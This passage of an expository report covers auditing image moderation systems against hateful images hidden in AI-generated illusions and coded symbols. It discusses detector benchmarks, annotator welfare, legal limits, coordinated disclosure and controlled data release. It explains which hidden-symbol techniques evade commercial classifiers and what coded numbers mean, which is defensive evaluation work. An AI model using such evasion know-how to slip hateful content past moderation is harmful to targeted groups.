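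Suppose the gate gives a weight of 0.6 to the smoothed view, 0.3 to the mask and 0.1 to the original. If the similarities to a swastika template are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the swastika's score before scaling is 0.48 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.65. If the similarities to a template for the digit 4 are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the digit's score is 0.51, so the system chooses the swastika. The trained gate relies mostly on the smoothed view for slurs and faint messages, and gives more weight to the figure views when a symbol is clear.

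A separate network decides whether the image is harmful. It uses the weighted mixture of the upload's seven embeddings and doesn't receive the name of the chosen template. The system can therefore match an image to a hateful symbol and still classify it as harmless. This limits the benefit of the library, because adding a new symbol lets the system recognize it but doesn't train the harm network to flag it. A platform could add a rule that flags any image matched to a hateful template, but it would have to measure the false alarms again.

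### Checking the 93.2%

The detector flagged 95.9% of the hateful images and passed 90.6% of the digit illusions, which gives the reported balanced accuracy of 93.2%. Chen and Soydaner averaged three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. Seven equally weighted views gave 89.1%, so most of the improvement over 79.5% came from more views. The learned weights added about four points, little more than the variation between runs.

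On the paper's test set of 1,170 images, the detector missed 41 hateful images and raised 17 false alarms. The false-alarm rate implies that 180 of the images are digit illusions. The other 990 would then be hateful, which fits the 4.1% miss rate. The total probably combines three runs of 390 images, each pairing 11 hateful messages and two digits with 30 scenes. If so, the same image could appear in more than one run, and the false-alarm rate would be based on at most six different digits.

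The test apparently also included illusions that no annotator could read. If these were as common as in the whole dataset, they made up about 155 of the 990. For the readable images, Chen and Soydaner report hit rates of 0.994 for slurs and 0.964 for symbols, which implies about 20 misses. The other 20 or so misses must then be unreadable images, so the detector flagged about 135 images in which no annotator saw a message.

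Those flags may be correct, because a detector might pick up fragments of a symbol that people overlook. But the detector would also produce them if it had learned to treat any shape other than a digit as hateful. Testing it on harmless control images with shapes other than digits would help show which explanation is right.

The split kept each message in either the training set or the test set, but HatefulIllusion contains two or three pictures of many symbols, so one swastika could be in the training set and a different one in the test set. The detector's 93.2% may therefore not fully reflect its weakness on unseen families of symbols. Chen and Soydaner also describe the detector as a tool for finding known messages, and it has no template to match if extremists invent a new one.

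The detector wrongly flagged about one in 11 harmless digit illusions. The hateful-illusion test doesn't include ordinary photographs. Because these make up most uploads, even a low false-alarm rate on them would send moderators many wrong flags. The detector would be easier to justify as a second check on images that another system has flagged as possibly containing a hidden message.

### Training a classifier on illusions

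Qu and colleagues tried a more direct repair by training CLIP to separate hateful from harmless illusions. They used about 3,000 images, half of them harmless, and kept a fifth for testing. They tried both a linear probe and prompt learning, which replaces the usual text descriptions with two learned embeddings, one for "hateful" and one for "harmless". Each image gets the label whose embedding is closer to its own.

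| Method | CLIP unchanged | CLIP retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.622 | 0.823 |
| Prompt learning | 0.637 | 0.938 |

Retraining the encoder helped far more than changing the method on top of it. The best version caught 94.7% of the hateful illusions with a precision of 0.931, meaning that about 7% of the images it flagged were harmless. The study's harmless images were more varied than Chen and Soydaner's.

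However, the paper doesn't state that the split kept all images of a message together in either the training set or the test set. Each hateful message has about 25 readable images, so a random split would put about 20 of them in the training set and five in the test set. The classifier would then already have seen practically every message in the test. It could score 0.938 by learning the 62 pictures of slurs and symbols, without being able to recognise a new one. Qu and colleagues warn that the dataset may be too small for training and could lead to overfitting, where a classifier learns the particular examples instead of a general rule.

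Fine-tuning can help VLMs read hidden messages, but the gains may not carry over to other kinds of images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on posts containing camouflaged words, which raised the share of such words it could read by about 56 percentage points. Most of the change was in the early layers of its vision encoder, so training can improve how a model processes images. In *SMSP*, however, fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 illusions of characters raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 22.9% on new images of that kind and only from 1.0% to 1.5% on hateful illusions. Giving the model smoothed copies of the images, without fine-tuning, raised its accuracy to 77.9% on the character illusions and 25.0% on the hateful ones.

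The results of 0.938 and 93.2% come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two detectors. A fair comparison would require training both on the same images, with all pictures of a given symbol in either the training set or the test set. It would also require holding back some harmless shapes from training and testing on illusions from a different generator. The results in *ControlTrace* show why the generator matters. Without further training, its network helped a VLM name 63.8% of the shapes in images from a setup similar to the one it was trained on, but only 4.8% in images from another setup.

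## Coded symbols and memes whose hate depends on context

Blurring or shrinking an image can reveal a hidden shape, but it doesn't help when every element is already visible and the viewer just doesn't know what it means. For example, a photograph might show a man in a shirt with the number 88 on it. Neo-Nazis use 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, according to a table of coded numbers in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026). A blurred copy of the photograph shows either the same 88 or no legible number. In a meme, blurring may also erase the caption that makes the picture hateful.

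A classifier can correctly identify the symbols and words in a hateful image and still allow it, so misses come mainly from misinterpreting what the content means. To test for this, the auditor needs images that look almost the same but differ in meaning.

### Matched pairs in the Hateful Memes Challenge

Facebook's researchers built such images for their 2020 contest. For each hateful meme in a set, they looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that would make it harmless. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) calls the harmless version a "benign confounder". *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is an insult over a picture of a skunk but a compliment over a picture of roses. The skunk picture is also harmless with a caption that only names the animal.

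A system that reads only captions gives the same answer for the skunk and the roses, so it must get one of them wrong. A system that looks only at pictures must likewise get one of the two skunk memes wrong. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), 40% of the memes in the original development and test sets are hateful because of the combination of picture and caption, and another 40% are confounders. A further 10% are hateful through the picture or caption alone, and the remaining 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

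An auditor who uses matched pairs should also score them as pairs. Suppose a system gives these invented results on 100 pairs:

| | Harmless version passed | Harmless version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful version flagged | 20 | 50 |
| Hateful version missed | 25 | 5 |

The hit rate is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 0.55. But in 75 of the 100 pairs, the system gave the same answer for the hateful version and the version with the hate removed.

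Matched pairs can still contain shortcuts. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that most of the hateful memes were made harmless by a caption that only describes the picture. A model could learn to label plain descriptions as harmless and score well without interpreting any of the insults. Writing the harmless captions in the same joking tone as the hateful ones would make this shortcut harder to use.

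In 2020, the best baseline model classified 64.7% of the memes correctly and people classified 84.7%. Models have since closed about half of that gap. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) measured 74.2% for GPT-5-mini and 76.2% for the best system they compared, an open model they had trained on the contest's memes and then adjusted further. They tested only fairly small models, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. A high score would be hard to interpret, though, because the memes have been public for six years and newer models may have seen them in training.

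### Results on newer memes

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a test of 5,000 memes. They made 500 basic memes, covering 25 ways of expressing or opposing hate, and adapted each one to ten target groups, such as Muslims, women and disabled people. The hateful memes include sarcastic compassion, masked slurs and visual metaphors. Some of the harmless ones are counter-speech that repeats hateful vocabulary.

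The researchers report accuracy and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, but not hit rates or false-alarm rates. Both missing rates can be calculated because the test set has 3,000 hateful and 1,500 harmless memes, and only one pair of rates fits each model's scores. This assumes that the models answered every question.

| Model | Accuracy, 2020 memes | Accuracy, new memes | Hit rate, new memes | False-alarm rate, new memes |
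|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.2% | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.6% | 54.8% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, adjusted | 69.8% | 76.1% | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| *Flagging every meme* | *49.0%* | *66.7%* | *1.00* | *1.00* |

GPT-5-mini flagged about three-quarters of the hateful memes and about the same share of the harmless ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. The unadjusted Qwen model flagged harmless memes more often than hateful ones. Across models, the false alarms included many memes with distorted lettering and much of the counter-speech. The typical misses were statements that express hate by pretending to say the opposite.

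The harmless memes are unusually hard to classify, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary uploads. They also come from only 150 basic memes, each repeated for ten groups, so the rates are less precise than they would be with 1,500 unrelated images. The adjusted model, whose internal activations the researchers shifted using 500 examples, did much better. Those examples came from the same benchmark and covered the same kinds of meme, so the model may have improved partly by learning the benchmark's conventions.

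*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested larger general models on 354 memes about COVID-19. The models had to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and "harmful" covered more than hate. Because they could give only these two answers, the AUC the study reports for each general model equals its balanced accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.78 |
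| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 0.52 |

A small classifier trained on memes from the same collection reached 88.0% accuracy, but this kind of classifier does much worse on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained one on memes about LGBTQ+ people, it scored 76.9% on new memes from that collection but only 61.1% on the Hateful Memes test. A platform could therefore use a trained classifier for a known type of meme, but should not expect it to work well on new types.

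### Recognising a symbol without judging it harmful

Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, separately tested how well vision language models (VLMs) recognize unsafe concepts in images and how well they judge whether the images are safe. They selected 1,567 images from UnsafeBench that show 75 unsafe concepts, including swastikas and sexual harassment. Eight VLMs first chose which of four concepts each image showed, then answered five general questions, such as whether the image was safe for social media.

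LLaVA-7B chose the right concept for 93% of the images but classified only 37% of them as unsafe. GPT-4V did best, choosing the right concept for 97% and classifying about 70% as unsafe. When the researchers described the same concepts in words instead of showing them, all eight models classified at least 81% as unsafe. The models could evidently identify the concepts as harmful in text but often failed to do so in images. In one case, LLaVA-7B described a person at a laptop but left out the words "You Loser" in the image.

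The recognition scores are somewhat inflated because the correct answer was always among the listed options, a list that a moderation system would not have, and because the researchers excluded the one-third of responses that chose no option. All the images were unsafe, so the researchers could not measure a false-alarm rate in this part of the study.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked three of the models about a specific use of each concept, either harmful or acceptable, such as showing a Confederate flag in a documentary about extremist movements. The table gives the share of images that each model called unsafe.

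| Model | General questions | Harmful use | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 52% | 88% | 67% |
| LLaVA-7B | 37% | 95% | 74% |
| InternLM | 42% | 91% | 60% |

Describing a harmful use made the models much more likely to object, but so did describing an acceptable one. Their balanced accuracy in telling the two uses apart was only 0.61 to 0.65. Words such as "extremist" in the question about the documentary may have triggered some of the objections. Giving a model context therefore doesn't ensure that it will use it correctly, so an auditor should test acceptable uses too.

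### Knowledge of obscure symbols

Models also miss hateful meaning when they don't recognise a symbol. In *From Meme to Threat*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked seven open VLMs about 39 hateful memes. One family celebrates Dylann Roof, a white supremacist who murdered nine Black churchgoers in 2015, by showing his bowl haircut. One model mistook the haircut for a white onion on a shield. Adding the meme's name to the prompt raised the average accuracy rating of LLaVA-7B's answers about this family from 3.1 to 4.2 out of 5. The name helped much less with better-known memes, and it made InstructBLIP's answers worse because the model tended to repeat the name instead of answering.

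Across all the memes, the models' average accuracy ratings without names ranged from 3.7 to 4.1. The models never had to decide whether to flag anything, so these ratings are not hit rates. Some questions also revealed the answer, such as by asking which community the image negatively stereotypes. Even so, a model sometimes described the Happy Merchant as playful humour. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examined how VLMs explain their verdicts on memes, likewise found that they relied on literal meaning and consistently failed to supply unstated world knowledge.

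In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of symbols, gestures and practices that are offensive in one part of the world and unremarkable elsewhere. They wrote 10,709 descriptions of everyday scenes with such elements, covering six world regions, and used 2,648 openly harmful descriptions for comparison. The guard model Llama Guard 4, given only the text, flagged 54.4% of the coded descriptions and 50.5% of the open ones, so it showed no particular weakness on coded material overall. However, it flagged only 37.1% of the scenes that were offensive for religious reasons.

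The researchers then generated an image from every description and ran the Stable Diffusion safety checker on them. It flagged 0.8% of the coded images and 3.1% of the open ones. These rates are low largely because the checker mainly detects sexual content. The images also came from an early version of Stable Diffusion, which may have failed to draw some of the symbols. Neither test has a false-alarm rate, because the comparison material was harmful too.

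Another of their experiments suggests that the right background knowledge helps a little. An AI judge rated the harm in the East Asian scenes at 7.67 out of 10 when its prompt included a background paragraph about that region, 7.45 with no background paragraph and 7.16 with one about Europe. Models can also learn background knowledge in training. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) teaches a model the background of memes before teaching it to classify them, and reports the best results so far on three hateful-meme benchmarks.

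No published study appears to have measured how often commercial image moderation APIs flag coded numbers, or how often they flag the same numbers when they are used innocently.

### A number with two meanings

An auditor could build a test around the number 88, which appears on sports shirts and birthday cakes as well as in neo-Nazi propaganda. A moderation classifier receives only the pixels, so it has to give a photograph of a shirt the same score whether a football fan or a neo-Nazi posts it. A reviewer would need to know that 88 can be a neo-Nazi code and then look for evidence of which meaning applies.

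| Image | What settles the meaning | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A racing car with the number 88 | The car | Harmless |
| A tattoo of 88 beside SS bolts | The second symbol | Hateful |
| A poster teaching parents about the code | The text of the poster | Harmless, documents hate |
| A man in a plain shirt with an 88 | The caption or the account's other posts | Undecided from the image alone |

The auditor should leave the last image out of the hit rate for products that accept only images, because any label would penalise those products for not using information they never received. For products that also accept text, the auditor can make a matched pair by giving the photograph two captions, such as one congratulating a grandfather on turning 88 and one celebrating Hitler's birthday.

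Knowing that an account belongs to an extremist isn't always enough to tell whether a post is hateful. In *IYKYK*, a study of language on extremist forums, De Kock and colleagues (2025) point out that members also use their private vocabulary to signal belonging while discussing harmless topics.

A policy can require a label that doesn't match what an image means. The hate policy that Xu and colleagues wrote for SafeVision lists the Celtic cross and the skull and crossbones as hateful, with no exceptions for context. Read literally, it covers an Irish gravestone and a warning label on a bottle of poison. The auditor should record what the image means and what the policy requires as separate labels. If SafeVision flags the gravestone, it has applied its policy correctly, and the platform needs to rewrite the policy.

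### Recording disagreement

Reviewers who know a code may still disagree about whether an image is hateful, and most datasets don't show this. In the Hateful Memes Challenge, three annotators rated each meme as hateful, harmless or "not sure", and the researchers combined the ratings into a single yes-or-no label. Qu, Backes and Zhang settled disagreements by majority vote. Jang and colleagues argue that majority labels discard real differences between cultures, yet they removed every disputed symbol before releasing their data. This makes scores easier to interpret but leaves out the cases on which moderators most need help.

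In the following invented example, ten people review four images. Five of them belong to the group that the images may be attacking.

| Image | Targeted group: "hateful" (of 5) | Others: "hateful" (of 5) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | Hateful |
| B | 4 | 2 | Hateful |
| C | 4 | 0 | Harmless |
| D | 0 | 1 | Harmless |

A system that flags A and B and passes C and D agrees with every majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. The auditor can instead calculate how often its decisions match individual reviewers. If *p* is the share of reviewers who call an image hateful, then

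agreement = *p* if the system flags the image, and 1 − *p* if it passes it

The average over the four images is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.75. No system could do better, because the reviewers disagree with each other.

Calculating agreement separately for each group reveals a difference that the majority vote hides. The system's agreement is 0.75 with each group, but the highest possible agreement is 0.90 with the targeted group and 0.80 with the others. The shortfall is three times as large for the targeted group, entirely because the system passes image C. Ma and colleagues, whose three annotators were all co-authors, warn that annotators may underestimate the harm of a meme that doesn't affect them.

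The audit file should therefore keep every individual rating, along with the reviewer's reason and any relevant background the reviewer agrees to share. Auditors can also collect ratings twice, before and after explaining the symbol's coded meaning. If the disagreement disappears after the explanation, some reviewers didn't know the symbol. Any disagreement that remains is a real dispute about intent, harm or the wording of the policy. The auditor can then report separately how often the system flags images that nearly all informed reviewers call hateful and how often it flags disputed ones.

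Results on disputed images matter because a change that reduces unnecessary blocking can also let more harmful content through. On *VLSU*, a benchmark of pictures combined with text, new instructions reduced Gemini 1.5's rate of wrongly blocking borderline content from 62.4% to 10.4%, but also reduced its rate of refusing clearly unsafe content from 90.8% to 53.9%.

Labels also need dates and places. Pepe the Frog was a harmless comic character before racists adopted it, and many people still use it innocently. The Nazis forced gay prisoners to wear a pink triangle, which gay rights activists later reclaimed as a symbol of pride. No published test appears to examine how image moderation systems treat reclaimed symbols. An auditor could include these symbols, have members of the relevant community rate them, and have the whole set reviewed again before each new audit. Keeping the old labels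 beside the new ones would show whether the hit rate changed because of the product or because of the symbols' meanings.

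## Reporting the results responsibly

Several people, including members of the groups under attack, will see hateful material when they rate the images, so the auditor's duties to them begin before the test. Vendors need a chance to respond before the results are published. Readers need enough detail to judge the results without being given a collection of propaganda that is ready to use.

### Looking after annotators

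University researchers usually need approval from an ethics board before they show people hateful images. For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues consulted their board, which had no ethical concerns as long as annotators didn't see images that are illegal to view or own. That is a weak condition, because legal images can still distress people who look at thousands of them.

The researchers labelled all the UnsafeBench images themselves to avoid exposing anyone else. Two of them judged each of 12,932 images, and a third person looked at the disagreements. Labelling within the team keeps the work away from outsourced moderators, who may earn as little as $1.80 an hour and face severe mental health problems, according to Hartmann and colleagues. But a doctoral student may find it hard to refuse a supervisor's request to label images, and a small team is unlikely to include people from every targeted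 group.

An auditor who recruits annotators should describe the material in words before they agree to take part, limit how many hateful images they see in a day, and pay them for the full session if they stop early. Annotators should be free to skip any category, including images that attack their own group, and should know whom to contact for counselling. People who explain what a symbol means to their community are doing expert work, so the auditor should pay them for it and offer them credit.

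The design of the test set also affects how many hateful images the annotator sees. Cutting HatefulIllusion's 30 scenes per message to 10 would reduce the number of images by two-thirds, from 1,860 to 620. If the correlation between results for the same message is 0.2, the audit would lose only about a fifth of its information, because the effective sample size would fall from about 274 to about 221.

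Moderation teams often blur or shrink disturbing images to protect their staff, but blurring or shrinking an illusion can make the hidden message easier to read. An opaque cover that the annotator removes when ready is safer. The same applies to the published report, where a blurred thumbnail might show a slur more clearly than the original image.

### Laws on banned symbols

Some countries restrict the display or distribution of extremist symbols. For example, Section 86a of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to distribute or publicly use the symbols of certain banned organisations, including Nazi ones. The law covers flags, badges, uniforms, slogans, greetings and symbols easily mistaken for the originals. It also applies to anyone who makes or stores material showing the symbols in order to distribute it. The maximum penalty is three years in prison.

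An exception in section 86, which also applies to section 86a, permits acts that serve research, teaching, art, civic education, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also ruled that people may display a Nazi symbol in a way that clearly expresses opposition to it, for example by crossing out a swastika.

Keeping swastika illusions on an encrypted drive for an audit carries little risk under section 86a. Publishing them for anyone to download is distribution, so the auditor would have to rely on the research exception. This matters for HatefulIllusion because five of its six creators work at CISPA, a research centre in Germany. The exception depends on the purpose of the act, so a release to named researchers for a stated project is probably easier to defend than an open download.

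Section 86a doesn't cover every image in such a test. The Confederate flag, for example, is not the symbol of an organisation banned in Germany. Slurs and antisemitic caricatures may fall under other laws, such as the one against incitement to hatred. An auditor should get legal advice for each country where the team stores, views or publishes the images.

### Terms of service and safe harbour

A vendor's terms of service can also restrict an audit. Sending hateful images to a moderation API is normal use, since customers buy the service to find such images, but testing general models is riskier. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, warn that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*,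 note that probing a model for harmful outputs still violates developers' usage policies. Some software contracts also forbid customers from publishing test results without permission, so the auditor needs to read the terms before paying for queries.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that only 48 had a disclosure policy that mentioned AI flaws. Of those policies, 67% included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the disclosure policies that didn't mention AI flaws.

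In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, which can include probing how a model behaves and trying to get past its safety measures. They also promise to take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties make claims against them.

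The protection has limits. It covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a social network could not authorise tests of a classifier that it rents from another vendor. According to HackerOne's guidance, adopting it doesn't extend a programme to new products. Companies also have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research applies to new programmes by default. A company's promise not to sue gives no protection against prosecution under a law such as section 86a.

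It isn't clear how many companies have adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement lists customers such as Anthropic and Goldman Sachs, but doesn't name any company as an adopter. Adopters display a badge on their programme page, so an auditor can check each vendor and save a dated copy of the page. If there is no badge, the auditor can ask for written permission that specifies the products and the kind of images, and grants the right to publish.

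### Telling vendors first

In software security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to respond before they publish, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. AI researchers have been slow to adopt it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) described a "zero notification paradigm", in which people who studied attacks on machine learning tended to publish without warning anyone. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argued that disclosure should cover ethical flaws, such as societal bias, as well as security flaws. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models and found that none reported coordinated disclosure. Some of those papers dealt only with older models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so there wasn't always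 an obvious company to contact.

Qu and colleagues did better in their 2025 audit of hateful illusions. They report telling the platforms, but only in one sentence that gives no date, so readers can't tell how long the platforms had to respond or whether the message reached the right team.

Finding the right team to report to can be difficult. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the AI vendors they studied had no public channel for reporting flaws. Vendors with a channel often reject reports about content. Policies mentioned harmful or insecure output 22 times, accepting such reports in 10 cases and excluding them in 12. Vendors commonly explained that the model was behaving as expected or that the problem had no measurable effect on security.

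A missed hateful image doesn't clearly fit any of these policies, because the classifier leaks no data and produces no harmful content. The closest category may be adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. The policies mentioned adversarial examples five times and accepted them in four of those cases. Microsoft's definition includes inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected output, and a swastika illusion that Azure always rates as safe arguably qualifies. Microsoft's decision to accept the report would also depend on which products its programme covers.

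Proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus mainly on jailbreaks, ways to get a model to ignore its safety rules. In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed public programmes for reporting them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies recommended a clearly defined scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They also advised developers to deal with known weaknesses before opening a programme.

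Nearly a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of leading models that had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Most of those routes required a non-disclosure agreement that could prevent a researcher from ever publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would alert all affected companies at once, give them a limited time to fix the problem, and then help the researcher publish. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities took an early step in this direction by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

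An auditor can notify all affected vendors on the same day and give them the same deadline before publication. Ninety days is a common choice in software security. The report to each vendor should include the product version, the flag rule, the results and a numbered sample of images in an encrypted file with a content warning. The auditor should avoid any agreement that lets a vendor block publication, but can agree to a short extension if the vendor is testing a fix.

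It is best not to send the vendor the whole test set, because it could block those exact files, or train its classifier on them, without getting any better at detecting new illusions. If the auditor keeps half the messages private, a retest on that half will show whether the fix works more generally.

A deadline is less useful for downloadable models such as Q16, because people who already have a copy will keep using it even if the developers release a better one. The auditor should still tell the developers about the flaw, and can suggest temporary measures to users, such as checking both the original image and a blurred copy. If a model no longer has a maintainer, the auditor could do what Lent and colleagues say security researchers sometimes do, and report the flaw to an emergency response team or a trusted community.

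### Releasing images and code

The strongest argument for releasing the images and code is that other people can check the work and build on it. Chen and Soydaner trained their detector on HatefulIllusion, and *SMSP* used a sample of it to test a repair. Lent and colleagues add that secrecy can hold back defenders, who have to rebuild an attack before they can protect against it. They found that 36% of the 80 papers they examined came without usable code.

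The same files can also help abusers. Nearly all the readable images in HatefulIllusion got past the commercial classifiers in the 2025 audit, and someone could post them without technical skill. Extremists have had guides to making such images since 2023, so the code probably adds less danger than the finished images do.

The comparison with software security is also imperfect, because a published software flaw is of little use to attackers once users have installed a fix, while a hateful image can still hurt the people who see it after one platform starts blocking it. Abusers can post it on another platform or print it on a billboard. This is a stronger reason to restrict the images than to restrict the code that scores them.

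UnsafeBench and HatefulIllusion share several authors but have different access terms. Qu and colleagues decided to share UnsafeBench only on request and for research, to balance the risks against the need for others to reproduce their results. Users must request access and wait for approval, according to Promptfoo's *UnsafeBench Plugin*, a guide to a testing tool that uses the dataset. An April 2026 copy of TrustAIRLab's code page for HatefulIllusion links directly to the images and lists no conditions, although the site that hosts them could set its own. The code for generating illusions is also public.

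The difference is hard to justify by content, since every readable image in HatefulIllusion's main set is hateful, while about 40% of UnsafeBench's images are unsafe in any way. HatefulIllusion also took five of its phrases from González-Pizarro and Zannettou (2022), who share their own image files only with hate-speech researchers who ask.

Several forms of release lie between an open download and complete secrecy.

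| Form of release | What other researchers can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gate | Download everything after accepting terms | Nobody checks who is asking |
| Reviewed requests | Download everything after approval | Someone has to answer requests for years |
| Code and results without hateful images | Check the scoring and calculations | They can't repeat the main test |
| Harmless stand-ins | Run the code and measure false alarms | They can't measure hits on hate |
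| Hosted test | Submit a system and receive its scores | They have to trust the host |

Gated access to a dataset may offer much less protection than it seems to. Any signed-in user who completes a form and accepts the terms automatically gets access to the *Hazardous Viewpoints Dataset*, a collection of synthetic text. For *HarmURLBench*, a set of web pages for safety research, the maintainers review each request by hand. Its users must also agree not to share the data and to delete material from their copies when asked. No agreement can stop a determined person from leaking the files, but manual review makes casual misuse harder.

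For hateful illusions, a sensible default is to publish the scoring code, the harmless controls and the overall results, and to share the hateful images on request, after review. HatefulIllusion includes 300 digit illusions that could serve as the public controls. The auditor can leave out any generation settings that readers don't need to judge the evidence. Reviewers should also consider requests from charities and independent researchers, who may know a targeted community well but have no university affiliation.

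A hosted test would protect the images best. The auditor keeps them on a private server, runs each submitted system and returns only its scores. This also keeps the images out of training data, so the test stays useful for longer. But vendors would need some examples to fix their products, and they might not want to hand over a classifier. For an online service, the auditor could send the images to the vendor's API, but the vendor could keep copies unless its terms forbid this.

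Image-level results need the same protection as the images, because a list of the hateful images each product let through would show abusers which ones to use. Results for each message are more useful to buyers and less dangerous, especially when a product misses almost everything, because abusers then learn little from the details. If a product catches most symbols but misses one, the auditor can tell the vendor at once and withhold that result until the deadline.

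Researchers also differ on whether to print slurs. Qu and colleagues replaced letters with asterisks, while Hartmann and colleagues printed offensive terms in full for transparency and put a warning on the first page. For an image audit, describing most messages in words is enough. One or two harmless illusions, such as the "OBEY" street scene, can show readers how the technique works.

### What the report must contain

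A reader should be able to tell exactly what the auditor tested and which conclusions the results support. Hartmann and colleagues' audit of text services is a useful model. It includes a table of each service's version, model date, price and query limit. The table also shows readers where vendors withheld information, as three of the five did with the date of their model.

The following record is for an invented audit of 60 hate symbols. Each symbol appears once openly and once hidden in an illusion, with a harmless control in each format. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

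| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Service A, version 2026-03-01 |
| Test dates | 1 to 5 June 2026 |
| Claimed coverage | Hate symbols in images, but not written slurs |
| Flag rule | "Hate symbols" at 0.5 or more, the vendor's default, chosen on 20 May |
| Explicit symbols flagged | 48 of 60 (80%, range 68% to 88%) |
| Hidden symbols flagged | 9 of 60 (15%, range 8% to 26%) |
| Harmless shapes in the open flagged | 3 of 60 (5%, range 2% to 14%) |
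| Harmless illusions flagged | 6 of 60 (10%, range 5% to 20%) |
| Results per message | Full table attached; 7 of the 9 hidden hits were swastikas |
| Vendor's reply | Told on 15 June, replied on 22 June, no fix announced by 13 September |
| Products not tested | Service B, whose terms forbid publishing results; Service C, which has no hate category for images |

The list of untested products matters because readers may otherwise assume that a missing product passed or that the auditor chose the worst ones. The results for each message are just as important, because without them a buyer could take the 15% as a rough guide to every symbol, when the service caught almost no hidden symbols other than swastikas.

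Summarizing this audit as "Service A misses 85% of hateful images" would be misleading. The figure is correct for the hidden symbols, but most readers would apply it to all hateful images on a platform, and the service caught 80% of the symbols shown openly. The summary also leaves out the version tested and the false alarms.

An auditor could fairly summarize the results by writing, "In June 2026, at its default setting, Service A flagged 48 of 60 hate symbols shown openly and 9 of 60 hidden in AI-generated scenes, but it also flagged 6 of 60 harmless scenes made in the same way." This lets readers see that the service works fairly well on explicit symbols but may not detect hidden ones at all. If the vendor updates the product, the auditor should add the new results beside the old ones instead of replacing them.

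### What platforms must disclose in the EU

An outside audit tests a product on chosen images, but only the platform knows how its whole system performs on real uploads. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish some of this information. Under Article 15, all but the smallest companies must report on their content moderation at least once a year, including the purposes of any automated tools, the safeguards applied to them, and indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error.

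Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The breakdown can help reveal weak moderation of text in smaller languages, but it is much less useful for a hidden symbol, which doesn't belong to any language.

The European Commission has introduced common templates to make the reports easier to compare. Platforms had to start collecting data for them in July 2025, and the first reports in the new format were due in early 2026. An error rate can still leave out the failures that matter most for concealed hate. Suppose a platform automatically removes 200,000 images and restores 4,000 of them after users appeal. It could report an error rate of 2%, but that figure would not include hateful illusions that stayed online or wrongly removed images whose owners never appealed.

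The DSA doesn't require separate figures for images that hide their message, so an average could mask a near-total failure on them. The Commission's public database of moderation decisions has a similar gap. Platforms must submit their reasons for removing or restricting content, and state whether they used automation, but they submit nothing about hateful images they missed.

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from the largest platforms if they need it to study certain serious risks to society, including the spread of illegal content, or measures against those risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules for this access took effect in October 2025. Regulators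 can also require data from these platforms to check that they comply with the law. The DSA's introductory text gives data on the accuracy and testing of moderation systems as an example.

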